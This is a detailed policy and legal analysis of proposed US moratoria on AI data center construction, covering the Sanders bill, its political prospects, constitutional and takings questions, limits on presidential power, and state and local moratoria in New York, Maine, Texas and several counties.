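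Some senators support local or statewide moratoria but have not endorsed a national one. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) names Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican who said he would "certainly support" local moratoria, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat who wants a statewide one. Warnock would exempt projects that do not raise water or electricity bills, pollute, or depend on nondisclosure agreements and sweetheart deals. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, has worked with Hawley on data center legislation but has not publicly called for a moratorium.

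### Cloud services, investment and jobs

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, says a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and "slow critical services," according to the Washington Examiner. This objection applies more to the halt on all new data centers that environmental groups requested in their December letter than to the Sanders bill. A full halt would eventually make storage and web hosting scarcer along with AI. The Sanders bill would probably let companies keep building air-cooled sites with ordinary racks, so most websites could still grow.

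Under a moratorium, AI services could expand only a little, if at all. Existing data centers would stay open, but their owners could not upgrade them, and demand for AI has been growing very quickly. The owners would have to ration computing power, perhaps by raising prices, limiting each customer's use or dropping less profitable services. Supporters who want to slow AI down would presumably count this as a benefit, but it could be hard on a hospital or small business that relies on AI and cannot outbid a larger customer.

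Critics also point to lost investment. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that data centers bring in tens of billions of dollars. Omaar writes in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* that if Congress cared about jobs, it would try to turn data centers into anchors for local industry "rather than legislating them out of existence."

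The AAUP replies that the country does not have to choose between good union jobs and democratic control of technology. The Sanders bill does require union labor standards on any data center built after the freeze, but those standards would help construction workers only once building resumed. An electrician on a half-built campus would lose that work the day the bill became law.

Sanders's stronger reply is that AI could destroy tens of millions of jobs, far more than data center construction creates. If he is right, and if a freeze would prevent or delay those losses, the lost construction work would be small by comparison. Both are big assumptions, and the second depends on how much computing power a freeze would hold back.

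### Electricity bills and rate reform

Making data centers pay for the power and grid improvements they need is a serious alternative to a moratorium for addressing the cost of living. Omaar argues that a bill aimed at utility costs would address how electricity markets work and how utilities divide costs among customers. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted by Newsweek, agreed with Hawley that households should not pay for the industry's infrastructure but called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response."

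Members of Congress have proposed at least three versions of this:

- The Ratepayer Protection Act would require states to consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the electricity infrastructure that serves them.
- The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts cover the associated grid costs.
- The GRID Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored in the Senate, would keep new data centers that need at least 20 megawatts off the grid, so they would have to find their own power.

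The first of these bills went furthest. Pallone's committee approved it unanimously in July, and the House passed it on September 16 (Merino, 2026, *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*). President Trump said he would have signed it, but Senate Democrats blocked it. Schumer called it "toothless," and he had a point, because a state could comply by considering the standard and then rejecting it. The other two bills would impose actual requirements.

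The White House prefers voluntary promises. In March 2026, companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI pledged to build or buy new power generation for their data centers and to pay for infrastructure upgrades. Wenonah Hauter of Food & Water Watch called the White House's efforts "hollow platitudes," and Sanders said voters needed more than voluntary assurances.

That is a good argument against the pledge but not against a binding law. If the only aim is to protect households from higher bills, rate reform looks like the better policy. It deals with the cost directly and lets companies that cover their own costs keep building. It would also address data centers already running, while a freeze would give their customers and neighbors little immediate relief. The case for a freeze is weaker still because data centers do not seem to have been the main cause of higher electricity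 prices so far.

Even if rate reform spares people near a data center higher electricity bills, it could worsen their air pollution. A company that has to supply its own power may well install gas turbines on site, as xAI did in Memphis. Rate reform also would not address job losses or loss of control over AI.

To address those dangers, Omaar recommends model evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and transparency requirements, which are more precise than a halt to building because they would apply to the models themselves. Supporters of the bill could reply that they want such rules too, since one of the conditions for ending the freeze is government review of AI products before release. AI safety groups disagree about whether a construction freeze is a sensible way to get those rules.

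Omaar also accuses Sanders of inconsistency for calling technology billionaires untrustworthy while citing their warnings about AI. This objection is less convincing, because people can reasonably distrust an executive's promises and still take notice when the same executive says the company's product is dangerous. The sponsors also rely on Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist rather than a technology billionaire.

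### China

Warner's main objection was that a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker." Burgum and Fetterman say much the same, and it is probably the objection that opponents from both parties share most widely.

Sanders dismissed the concern, according to the Washington Times. His bill partly addresses it by banning hardware exports, a ban that would almost certainly cover China. The ban could make it harder for Chinese companies to get American chips, but it would not stop them from using chips they already had or chips made in China, nor would it stop the Chinese government from building data centers.

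The objection that a construction freeze would hand China the lead holds only if the freeze would slow American AI, and Warner and Sanders agree that it would. If companies could keep making rapid progress with the data centers they already own, a freeze would give China less of an advantage but also do less for human survival. An opponent can't consistently argue both that a freeze wouldn't slow AI and that it would hand China the lead, unless the harm has another cause, such as too little compute to serve customers.

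### An objection from the left

Some critics share Sanders's distrust of the technology companies but think a moratorium is the wrong response. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" and "a massive strategic blunder for the Left." It argues that blocking construction is a tempting shortcut that creates no public body to oversee how companies develop AI. It also predicts that a moratorium would concentrate wealth further, the opposite of what its supporters want.

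Supporters see the moratorium as a way to allow time for democratic oversight. The AI Now Institute wants local governments, states and utility commissions to use that time to write their own rules. The Sanders bill would go further by keeping the freeze in place until Congress had passed rules, including a local right to reject data centers. Because AI companies could no longer build new data centers while Congress argued, they would have a reason to help pass legislation.

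But they could also spend their money on repealing the freeze, which would take only one short law. And if Congress can't agree on AI regulation now, stopping construction would not make it easier to agree. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios, "A pause is fine — but then what?" The bill lists many goals but leaves almost all the work of designing institutions to later legislation.

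### The votes in the new Congress

Any bill that has not become law dies when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would then have to reintroduce their bill and collect new cosponsors. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that someone would probably propose a similar bill, but it was "unclear how much steam it will gain."

The House, where Democrats won a large majority, is the easier chamber. A bill needs 218 votes there if every member is present. Pallone could give the bill a hearing and a committee vote, and McGovern could help bring it to the floor. They would still have to persuade about 200 members beyond those who had sponsored it by August, probably against Jeffries's wishes.

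Democrats won at least a 51–49 Senate majority, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). Opponents can delay most bills indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so a moratorium would need nine Republican votes even if all 51 members of the Democratic caucus supported it. Hawley is the only Republican supporter so far, and his vote would offset the loss of Fetterman, a Democrat who opposes a moratorium.

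Democrats could try to avoid the 60-vote threshold. Senate rules let a simple majority pass certain budget bills, but the provisions must be mainly about taxes or spending. A tax on data centers might qualify, but a ban on building them almost certainly would not. A majority could also abolish the 60-vote rule for ordinary legislation, which would take nearly every Democrat in a caucus of 51.

Even if Congress passed the bill, President Trump would probably veto it. An override would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. Even with a united caucus, Senate Democrats would need 16 Republicans. A moratorium is therefore very unlikely to become law before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or accepts one as part of a larger deal.

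Democrats could take smaller steps sooner, such as holding hearings, demanding documents from companies and attaching conditions to spending bills that Trump needs to sign. Pingree's subcommittee, for example, might try to bar the Interior Department from spending money to approve data centers on federal land. Pallone's threat of a moratorium could also help in negotiations over weaker rules, though companies may not take it very seriously because they also know it lacks the votes.

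The next president's view will matter more, and most of the Democrats who might run have avoided the question. Before the midterms, Axios asked nearly 20 of them whether they backed a moratorium. About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna had supported a pause, and Khanna's support was limited to three states. Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make data centers cover their own energy costs. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly said there should be "no data centers in communities that don't want them."

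Some Republican candidates have gone further. Mike Rogers, who lost the Senate race in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium, and Stacy Garrity, the nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, worries that Vice President JD Vance could endorse a moratorium before any leading Democrat except Ocasio-Cortez does. Vance would have to break with Trump's policy to do so.

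## Whether the federal government has the power to halt construction

Congress almost certainly has the power to stop companies from building AI data centers, though it might have to compensate some of them. A president acting alone almost certainly lacks that power, but could refuse to lease federal land and slow some permits. Most data centers stand on private land, where state and local officials decide what companies can build.

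### Congress's power over private construction

The Constitution gives Congress specific powers, which do not include a general power over land use. Congress would rely on the Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate commerce "among the several States." The Supreme Court has interpreted this to cover the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways; the vehicles, people and goods that move between states; and local activities that together have a substantial effect on interstate commerce.

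Data centers might qualify as channels or instruments of interstate commerce because they are part of the internet. Lower courts have widely held that the internet is both, according to Legis1's summary of a September 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research office. No court has decided whether the same is true of data centers. Congress would have a stronger argument that building them substantially affects interstate commerce, because the Supreme Court has upheld federal control over much smaller and more local activities.

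In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld a penalty against Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had harvested 239 bushels of wheat more than a federal quota allowed. Filburn argued that wheat for use on the farm was not interstate commerce, but the Court reasoned that many farmers doing the same thing would together affect the national market. A large data center is an easier case for federal power, since it can cost billions of dollars and serve customers in every state. *Wickard* would matter more for a small site, such as a university cluster used only by the university's own researchers, because a court could consider its effects together with those of every similar cluster.

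In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could prohibit patients from growing marijuana at home for medical use, even though California allowed it. Congress can therefore ban an activity completely, even where a state permits it, so Virginia could not exempt its data centers from a federal freeze.

Opponents could still argue that construction is a local matter. Mining companies made a similar argument in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), challenging a federal law that regulated strip mining on private land and required companies to restore the land afterward. The Court upheld the law because Congress had a rational basis for finding that strip mining affected interstate commerce. The findings in the Sanders bill do less to show such a connection, since they barely mention the interstate market for computing. Courts do not require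 findings about commerce, but the sponsors could easily add some.

*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the most famous recent limit on the Commerce Clause, would not help opponents of a moratorium much. Five justices concluded in that case that Congress could not use the clause to make people buy health insurance, because that would force them into commerce. A moratorium would instead stop companies from building data centers they already want to build.

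Vague wording is a more realistic ground for a challenge. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Court said that Congress must use exceedingly clear language to significantly change the balance between federal and state power, or the government's power over private property. The Sanders bill is clear enough about a gigawatt campus but much less clear about which small sites run AI "at scale," so a court might interpret that phrase narrowly and let the university build.

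In *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple*, Davidson (2026) reports that analysts consider it untested whether the federal government has unlimited authority to regulate data centers. But they were discussing bills about energy use, some of which would shift power over electricity rates from the states to the federal government. A ban on construction would avoid many of the disputes those bills raise because it would not set rates.

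Congress has usually left decisions like these to the states, though mostly by choice. For example, it has generally deferred to them on how to allocate water within their borders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026).

Congress could also discourage construction through taxes. In *NFIB*, the Court upheld the health insurance requirement as a tax, even though the Commerce Clause did not authorize it. A heavy tax on the electricity that AI data centers use could make many projects unprofitable without prohibiting them.

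### Orders to companies and orders to states

Congress can forbid a company to build a data center, but it cannot order a state to refuse the company a permit. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. Congress could have banned sports betting directly, but the Constitution does not allow it to tell state legislatures what laws they can pass.

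The freeze in the Sanders bill would probably pass this test because it prohibits construction without requiring state officials to do anything. It could also apply to a state university's data center, since Congress can regulate states when it applies the same rule to private companies.

The bill also lets the secretary of energy make future permits conditional on compliance, which could cause problems. The secretary could apply this condition to federal permits but could not make a county withhold a building permit.

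The other is the requirement that governments not subsidize data centers after the freeze. If Congress ordered state legislatures to stop offering tax breaks, the law would look much like the one in *Murphy*. Congress could instead forbid companies to accept the tax breaks, or limit certain federal grants to states that do not offer them. States must have a real choice about accepting such conditions. In *NFIB*, the Court held that Congress could not threaten to cut off all existing Medicaid funding to states that refused to expand the program.

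The law firm Vorys notes that developers may be able to challenge a local moratorium for placing an undue burden on interstate commerce. They could not use that argument against a federal moratorium, because the rule against such burdens applies only to state and local governments.

### When the government would owe compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the owner severely enough. A developer who successfully challenged a moratorium on this ground would normally get money rather than permission to build. Claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 usually go to the Court of Federal Claims, and a permanent Treasury fund pays the judgments. The compensation requirement would therefore mainly affect how much a moratorium costs taxpayers.

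Owners have the strongest claim when a regulation removes all economic value from their land. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before South Carolina banned houses there. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a total loss of economic use is a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. Few data center developers could show a total loss, because their land could still hold a warehouse or a farm. Under the Sanders bill, it could probably also hold an air-cooled data center with ordinary racks.

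Most developers would have to rely on *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to allow an office tower of more than 50 stories above Grand Central Terminal, and the Court decided that the owner was not entitled to compensation. It considered three factors:

- the economic impact of the regulation on the owner
- how far the regulation interfered with the owner's "investment-backed expectations"
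- the character of the government's action, such as whether it physically occupied the property or adjusted the benefits and burdens of economic life for the common good

The Court gave no formula for weighing these factors, so the results are hard to predict, but owners usually lose.

A temporary restriction can also be a taking. *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) arose after a flood destroyed a church's campground and the county banned rebuilding. The Court held that if a regulation is a taking, the government must pay for the time it was in force, even if it later repeals the regulation. The Court did not decide whether this ban was a taking, and a California court later decided that it was not.

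*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) is the closest precedent for a moratorium. Landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while the agency wrote a plan to protect the lake. They argued that *Lucas* entitled them to automatic compensation because they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Court disagreed, 6–3, reasoning that the land would recover its value when the moratorium ended and that automatic payments could make ordinary planning delays too expensive or encourage hasty decisions. But it suggested that courts might view any moratorium longer than a year with "special skepticism," and it did not decide whether the landowners could have won under *Penn Central*.

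Developers would have some better arguments against the Sanders bill than the Tahoe landowners had in their case. The Tahoe agency was writing a plan that it had the power to finish, while the Sanders freeze would continue until Congress passed several laws that would be difficult to pass. Vorys says claims may be stronger when officials keep extending a moratorium or when it works as a ban in practice. The Sanders bill would also stop projects on which companies had already spent large sums. But even a permanent freeze would not automatically entitle developers to compensation under *Lucas* if their land still had other valuable uses.

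### One developer's claim

Take a company that is halfway through building a 200-megawatt campus with liquid cooling when the freeze begins. It has spent $600 million, and the unfinished site would have sold for the same amount the day before. Now the most valuable legal use is to turn the buildings into warehouses or an ordinary data center, and the site would sell for only $150 million. (These numbers are invented.)

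The company's loss of $450 million, or 75 percent of the site's value, is a serious economic impact, but the Court has upheld regulations that caused proportional losses at least as large. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), it upheld zoning that reduced the value of an owner's land by about 75 percent, and in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a ban on brickmaking that reduced a brickyard's value from $800,000 to $60,000.

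The company would probably lose much less under a freeze with a fixed end date than under one that might never end. If the freeze were set to last exactly three years, a buyer would know that the campus could eventually open, so most of the loss would be the cost of waiting. If investors want a return of 8 percent a year, tying up $600 million for three years costs them $144 million, or 24 percent of the site's value. The company would also have some of the other costs that Troutman Pepper Locke associates with delay, such as idle labor, equipment storage and extra insurance.

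The company's expectations are the strongest part of its case. If it bought the land and obtained its permits before anyone proposed a national moratorium, it had little reason to expect one. It could also point to President Trump's July 2025 executive order to speed up data center construction. A company that started building in 2027 would have known about the Sanders bill, which would weaken its claim but not automatically defeat it.

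The two sides would disagree most about the character of the government's action. The government could describe the freeze as an ordinary safety law that applies to the whole industry. The company could reply that existing data centers would keep running the same models, so the law makes only those who happened to be building pay for a benefit meant for everyone.

The company might also seek compensation for chips it could not install. That claim would be weaker, because the Court said in *Lucas* that owners of personal property should expect that new regulations might make it worthless. Still, the company could have trouble selling the chips, because the freeze would prevent other AI data centers from using them for upgrades and the bill would ban most exports.

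The company would probably lose its case if Congress lifted the freeze within a year or two. After five years, with the buildings decaying and no legislation in sight, it would have a much better chance. If many developers won similar claims, the government could owe billions of dollars.

Congress could greatly reduce this risk by setting an end date or exempting projects already under way. But an exemption would let companies keep adding capacity for some time after the freeze began.

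### Why the ending conditions would not bind a later Congress

The Sanders bill's conditions for ending the freeze could not bind a later Congress. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that one legislature cannot limit the powers of the next. A later Congress could therefore repeal the freeze even if the bill's conditions on AI product approval, wealth sharing and union jobs had not been met.

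The bill would require a later law to end the freeze expressly, but that requirement would not bind Congress either. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court said that a later Congress can change an earlier law or make exceptions to it, expressly or by implication. For example, if Congress passed a law directing the Department of Energy to build a particular AI supercomputer, a court would probably treat it as an exception to the freeze, even if the law did not mention the moratorium. Courts would want clear evidence that Congress intended the exception, so companies could not rely on vague statements in support of AI.

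The conditions would still have some legal force. A president could not end the freeze by announcing that existing AI rules were good enough, and the freeze would continue if Congress did nothing. A repeal, like most bills, would need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so 41 senators could keep the freeze in place even if most members of Congress wanted to end it. The ability to block a repeal would give supporters more bargaining power than the conditions would.

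A president who opposed the freeze could weaken it even without a repeal. The bill contains no fines and does not expressly let private citizens sue, so enforcement would depend largely on the executive branch. The law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app is a recent precedent. After it took effect in January 2025, Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it.

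### What a president could do without Congress

Trump wants to speed up data center construction, so a presidential freeze is mainly a question for a future president. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading case on presidential power, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order for the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, less certain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Congress has not authorized a general freeze on private data centers. A president who imposed a freeze after Congress had voted down the Sanders bill would be in an even weaker position.

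A president would therefore have to find the authority in an older law written for another purpose. The Supreme Court has become skeptical of such uses of older laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not use an older section of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal, because an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance.

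A year earlier, the Court had blocked a national eviction moratorium during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had relied on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. A president who tried to use air permits to stop an entire industry from building would face much the same objection.

A president has the most control over construction on federal land. The Department of Energy selected four of its sites for AI data centers and energy projects in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). A later president could decline to offer more land, but the government might owe damages if it canceled leases that companies had already signed. Neither step would affect data centers on private land.

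Federal environmental review would not stop many of those either. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major federal actions, such as issuing certain permits. A company that builds on private land with its own money and needs only state and local permits may not need a federal review. Where the law applies, agencies must consider environmental harm but do not have to reject projects that cause it.

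Air permits affect more projects, mostly because of their generators. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and its environmental agency listed 184 existing preconstruction air permits for them. Most of the data center permits it had issued were for diesel backup engines. State and local agencies issue most of these permits under rules that the EPA approves. A president could have the EPA propose stricter rules, but the agency would have to base them on air pollution rather than the risks of AI. Developers might avoid some of the rules by using grid power and batteries. The EPA is moving in the other direction. In May 2026, it proposed letting companies start construction before they receive federal air permits, which it said would help AI infrastructure, according to East Idaho News' *Data center battles started in the states. Now it's Congress under siege*.

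Restricting access to the electricity grid could affect far more capacity. Only about a quarter of planned data center capacity is meant to use its own power plants, according to an industry analysis cited in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). However, a president cannot simply order the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to disconnect the rest. FERC generally acts independently, and it has no such authority over most of the Texas grid.

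FERC's power over how data centers connect to the grid is also unsettled, and two Senate bills would clarify it. In October 2025, the energy secretary directed FERC to begin writing rules for timely and "non-discriminatory" connections. In June 2026, FERC told the regional grid operators under its authority to show that their rules dealt properly with large electricity users, or to propose changes. Using this process to turn away only AI data centers would be difficult, because federal law prohibits undue discrimination in transmission service. Developers that lost access to the grid might also build their own gas plants.

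Emergency powers are broader, but they still depend on specific laws. On May 18, 2026, the Department of Energy authorized PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, to make data centers run their backup generators as a last resort to prevent blackouts. Lawson and colleagues note that such orders are temporary and meant to keep the grid reliable. They would be a poor basis for an indefinite halt to construction.

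The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict transactions involving foreign property interests during a declared emergency. It might allow a president to block a foreign investor in a data center, but probably not a wholly American project. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that the Court will not accept every presidential claim of emergency power. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct scarce materials toward national defense. A president might try to use it to divert transformers and gas turbines from data centers, but would have to show a real defense need for the equipment.

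Some opponents of data centers worry more about a president using emergency powers to build them. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* recommends that Congress prevent presidents from using such powers to override state and local zoning. Trump's July 2025 order left state permits, zoning and energy rules in place, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy. The states' authority over these matters would also limit a president who wanted to stop construction by executive order.

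### The export-control order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the Trump administration showed that a president can sometimes apply an existing law very broadly. Early that month, Trump issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing of AI models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably identify which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

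The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license to export something. It can send these letters without first asking for public comment, and had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

The difficult question is whether someone who sends a prompt to a model receives its technology. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the government's authority plausible but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to American online software. The House had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical, because users see only the model's answers, not its weights (the numbers that make it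 work) or source code. It also notes that the government cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but restricted users from every country.

A company sued on June 23, but the administration lifted the ban after several weeks, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank. The government had removed two leading models from the market without first having to defend its legal theory in court.

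This precedent would not help much with a construction freeze. Export law covers exports and the release of technology to foreigners, and an American company building a data center in Wisconsin is doing neither. Developers would also have more reason to fight a freeze, since they could lose much of their investment if construction stopped for years.

A president might have more success restricting imports, because most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets a president limit imports that threaten national security, after the Commerce Department has investigated them. A president could argue that imported chips pose such a threat because of the AI systems they make possible. That would be a new use of the law and might well fail in court, but it would at least apply to imports rather than domestic construction.

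## What state and local moratoria have done to construction

State and local moratoria have stopped or delayed individual data centers, but there is little sign so far that they have reduced total construction nationwide. Officials often let advanced projects continue, and developers blocked in one county can look for land in the next. Still, these moratoria are the best American evidence of what happens to partly approved projects during a freeze and whether officials use the time to write rules.

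### New York's executive order

New York was the first state to impose a statewide moratorium. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, directing the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The order covers expansions as well as new sites.

New York's pause freezes discretionary permits, which officials can refuse after weighing a project's effects on air, water or wetlands, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). A company can still build if it already has its state permits or needs only local zoning approval and a building permit.

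The order also exempts:

- applications that the agency had deemed complete before July 14
- data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education
- data centers used mainly for research, including those of Empire AI, a research consortium, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*

Hochul was concerned about electricity costs, water and the effects on nearby communities. The research exemption would make little sense if the aim were to slow AI, since Empire AI exists to do AI research.

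New York's pause ends only when the state's Department of Public Service finishes a broad environmental study, and the order sets no deadline for the study, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Hochul has said the pause should last about a year, however, and Quartz (2026) reported a year as the maximum. The moratorium in the Sanders bill would also end on an event rather than a date, but New York's condition is much easier to meet because one agency can finish a study without waiting for a legislature to agree on AI policy.

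It is hard to say how much construction New York's order has stopped. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives the value of the state's pipeline in its headline, but notes that much of it was still in early planning. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid. That is more than half the combined capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, although New York has not been a leading market, partly because its commercial electricity is expensive. Developers probably would not have built most of the requested capacity even without a moratorium.

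At least one large project seems to be treating the order as a delay. Stream Data Centers wants to build at STAMP, an industrial park in Genesee County. The day before Hochul signed the order, more than 30 state legislators and several community groups urged the environmental agency to withhold permits for the site (WXXI News, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). Plug Power, which is selling the land, said its $142 million deal with Stream would go ahead anyway, with a final deadline in March (Ashley, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*, 2026).

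New York has started writing rules. The order required a framework, due in mid-September, to help towns negotiate benefits from developers. It also required a technical conference on connecting data centers to the grid, which the state held on October 28, and a white paper with detailed proposals by February 12, 2027. Officials must consider a fund that developers would pay into up front for grid improvements, and assess whether the state needs new water rules, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Separately, Hochul plans to ask the legislature to repeal sales tax exemptions for data centers.

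Some of the moratorium's supporters are unhappy with this work. In November, 24 groups, including the environmental law organization Earthjustice, complained that the draft plan for the study concentrated on grid connections and neglected bills, air quality, water and noise. New York City raised similar concerns. The groups also asked the state to consider a mandatory permit, because even the largest data centers can avoid state permitting, depending on where and how companies build them (readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026)). Later that month, Earthjustice objected that presenters at the October conference had assumed fossil fuels would power data centers until 2035–2040, and asked for a second conference focused on renewable energy (readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026)).

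Lawyers expected developers to challenge the order. A developer could argue that a governor alone cannot suspend permitting, or that a company that had already invested heavily had a vested right to finish its project under the old rules. Nobody had sued when the law firm Thompson Hine described the order in *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*.

The legislature's bill is stricter. The Senate passed it 44–16 and the Assembly 102–39 on June 4, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). It would bar the environmental agency for one year from issuing permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more, and would create separate electricity and water rates for large sites. But it would exempt projects already under construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium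 Bill*.

On December 2, the bill had not yet reached Hochul, and many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ had predicted in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* that she would probably veto it by the end of the year. A developer planning a 40-megawatt site, which the executive order does not cover, therefore still does not know whether it will face a moratorium.

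### Maine's veto and the Texas audit

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. In spring 2026, its legislature voted to bar permits for data centers until November 2027, a pause of about 18 months. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April, so it did not stop any construction. She vetoed it because it did not exempt one particular project, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Mills said the project "enjoys strong local support from its host community and region," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*.

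In Maine, a single popular project was enough to defeat a moratorium that had passed both chambers. The federal bill could face similar opposition because it has no exemption for work in progress. It would stop many such projects at once, and each has a representative and two senators who might object.

Texas ordered a weaker pause, but it covered far more proposed capacity. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to audit data centers awaiting connection. ERCOT could not approve any connections until the audit was complete, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*.

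The audit covered 250 to 300 projects, mostly data centers, with a combined demand of 200 gigawatts, more than twice the Texas grid's record demand. But ERCOT had already planned to spot-check these projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Abbott's order mainly moved the checks to the front of the process and added a few requirements. Industry leaders supported the order, and policy watchers doubted that it would do much to curb growth (Cobler, 2026, *Texas' data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support*).

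By November 18, Texas environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again (Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

The 200 gigawatts is also a reason to be careful with figures for "halted" capacity, because it is twice what Ostrovsky thinks all American AI data centers could demand by the end of the decade. Texas could reject half of the projects in that total without reducing national construction, if nobody was going to build them.

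### Local moratoria

Local moratoria are much more common, and some projects have ended after one. In Howell Township, a community of about 8,000 people in southern Michigan, a developer wanted a zoning exemption for a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. On September 23, 2025, hundreds of residents came to a planning meeting that usually drew about three. More than a hundred spoke against the project, and the meeting went on past 2 a.m., according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. The township adopted a six-month moratorium in November, and the developer later withdrew.

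The moratorium may not have been the main reason the Howell developer withdrew. Large campuses take around two years to build, so a developer with good prospects could have waited six months. The Howell developer needed a favorable zoning decision and had just seen how unpopular that decision would be.

In Citrus County, Florida, opposition also seems to have mattered more than the moratorium. The county had put a moratorium on future data center projects, but hearings on an existing proposal were still scheduled when the applicant withdrew it in June 2026 after a backlash from residents (Espy (2026), in *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled*).

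The link is clearer in Oldham County, Kentucky, where a draft moratorium would have exempted permit applications that developers had already submitted. Officials removed that exemption, and a developer who had applied to build a 100-megawatt data center gave up on the county as a result, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. The moratorium was to last 150 days, but in November 2025 the county extended it until suitable regulations are in place.

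A moratorium without an exemption can also lead to a lawsuit. Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted a 12-month moratorium that blocked a planned 750-megawatt project on land zoned for heavy industry. The developer sued, claiming it had invested $11 million and had vested rights before the moratorium began (North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026)).

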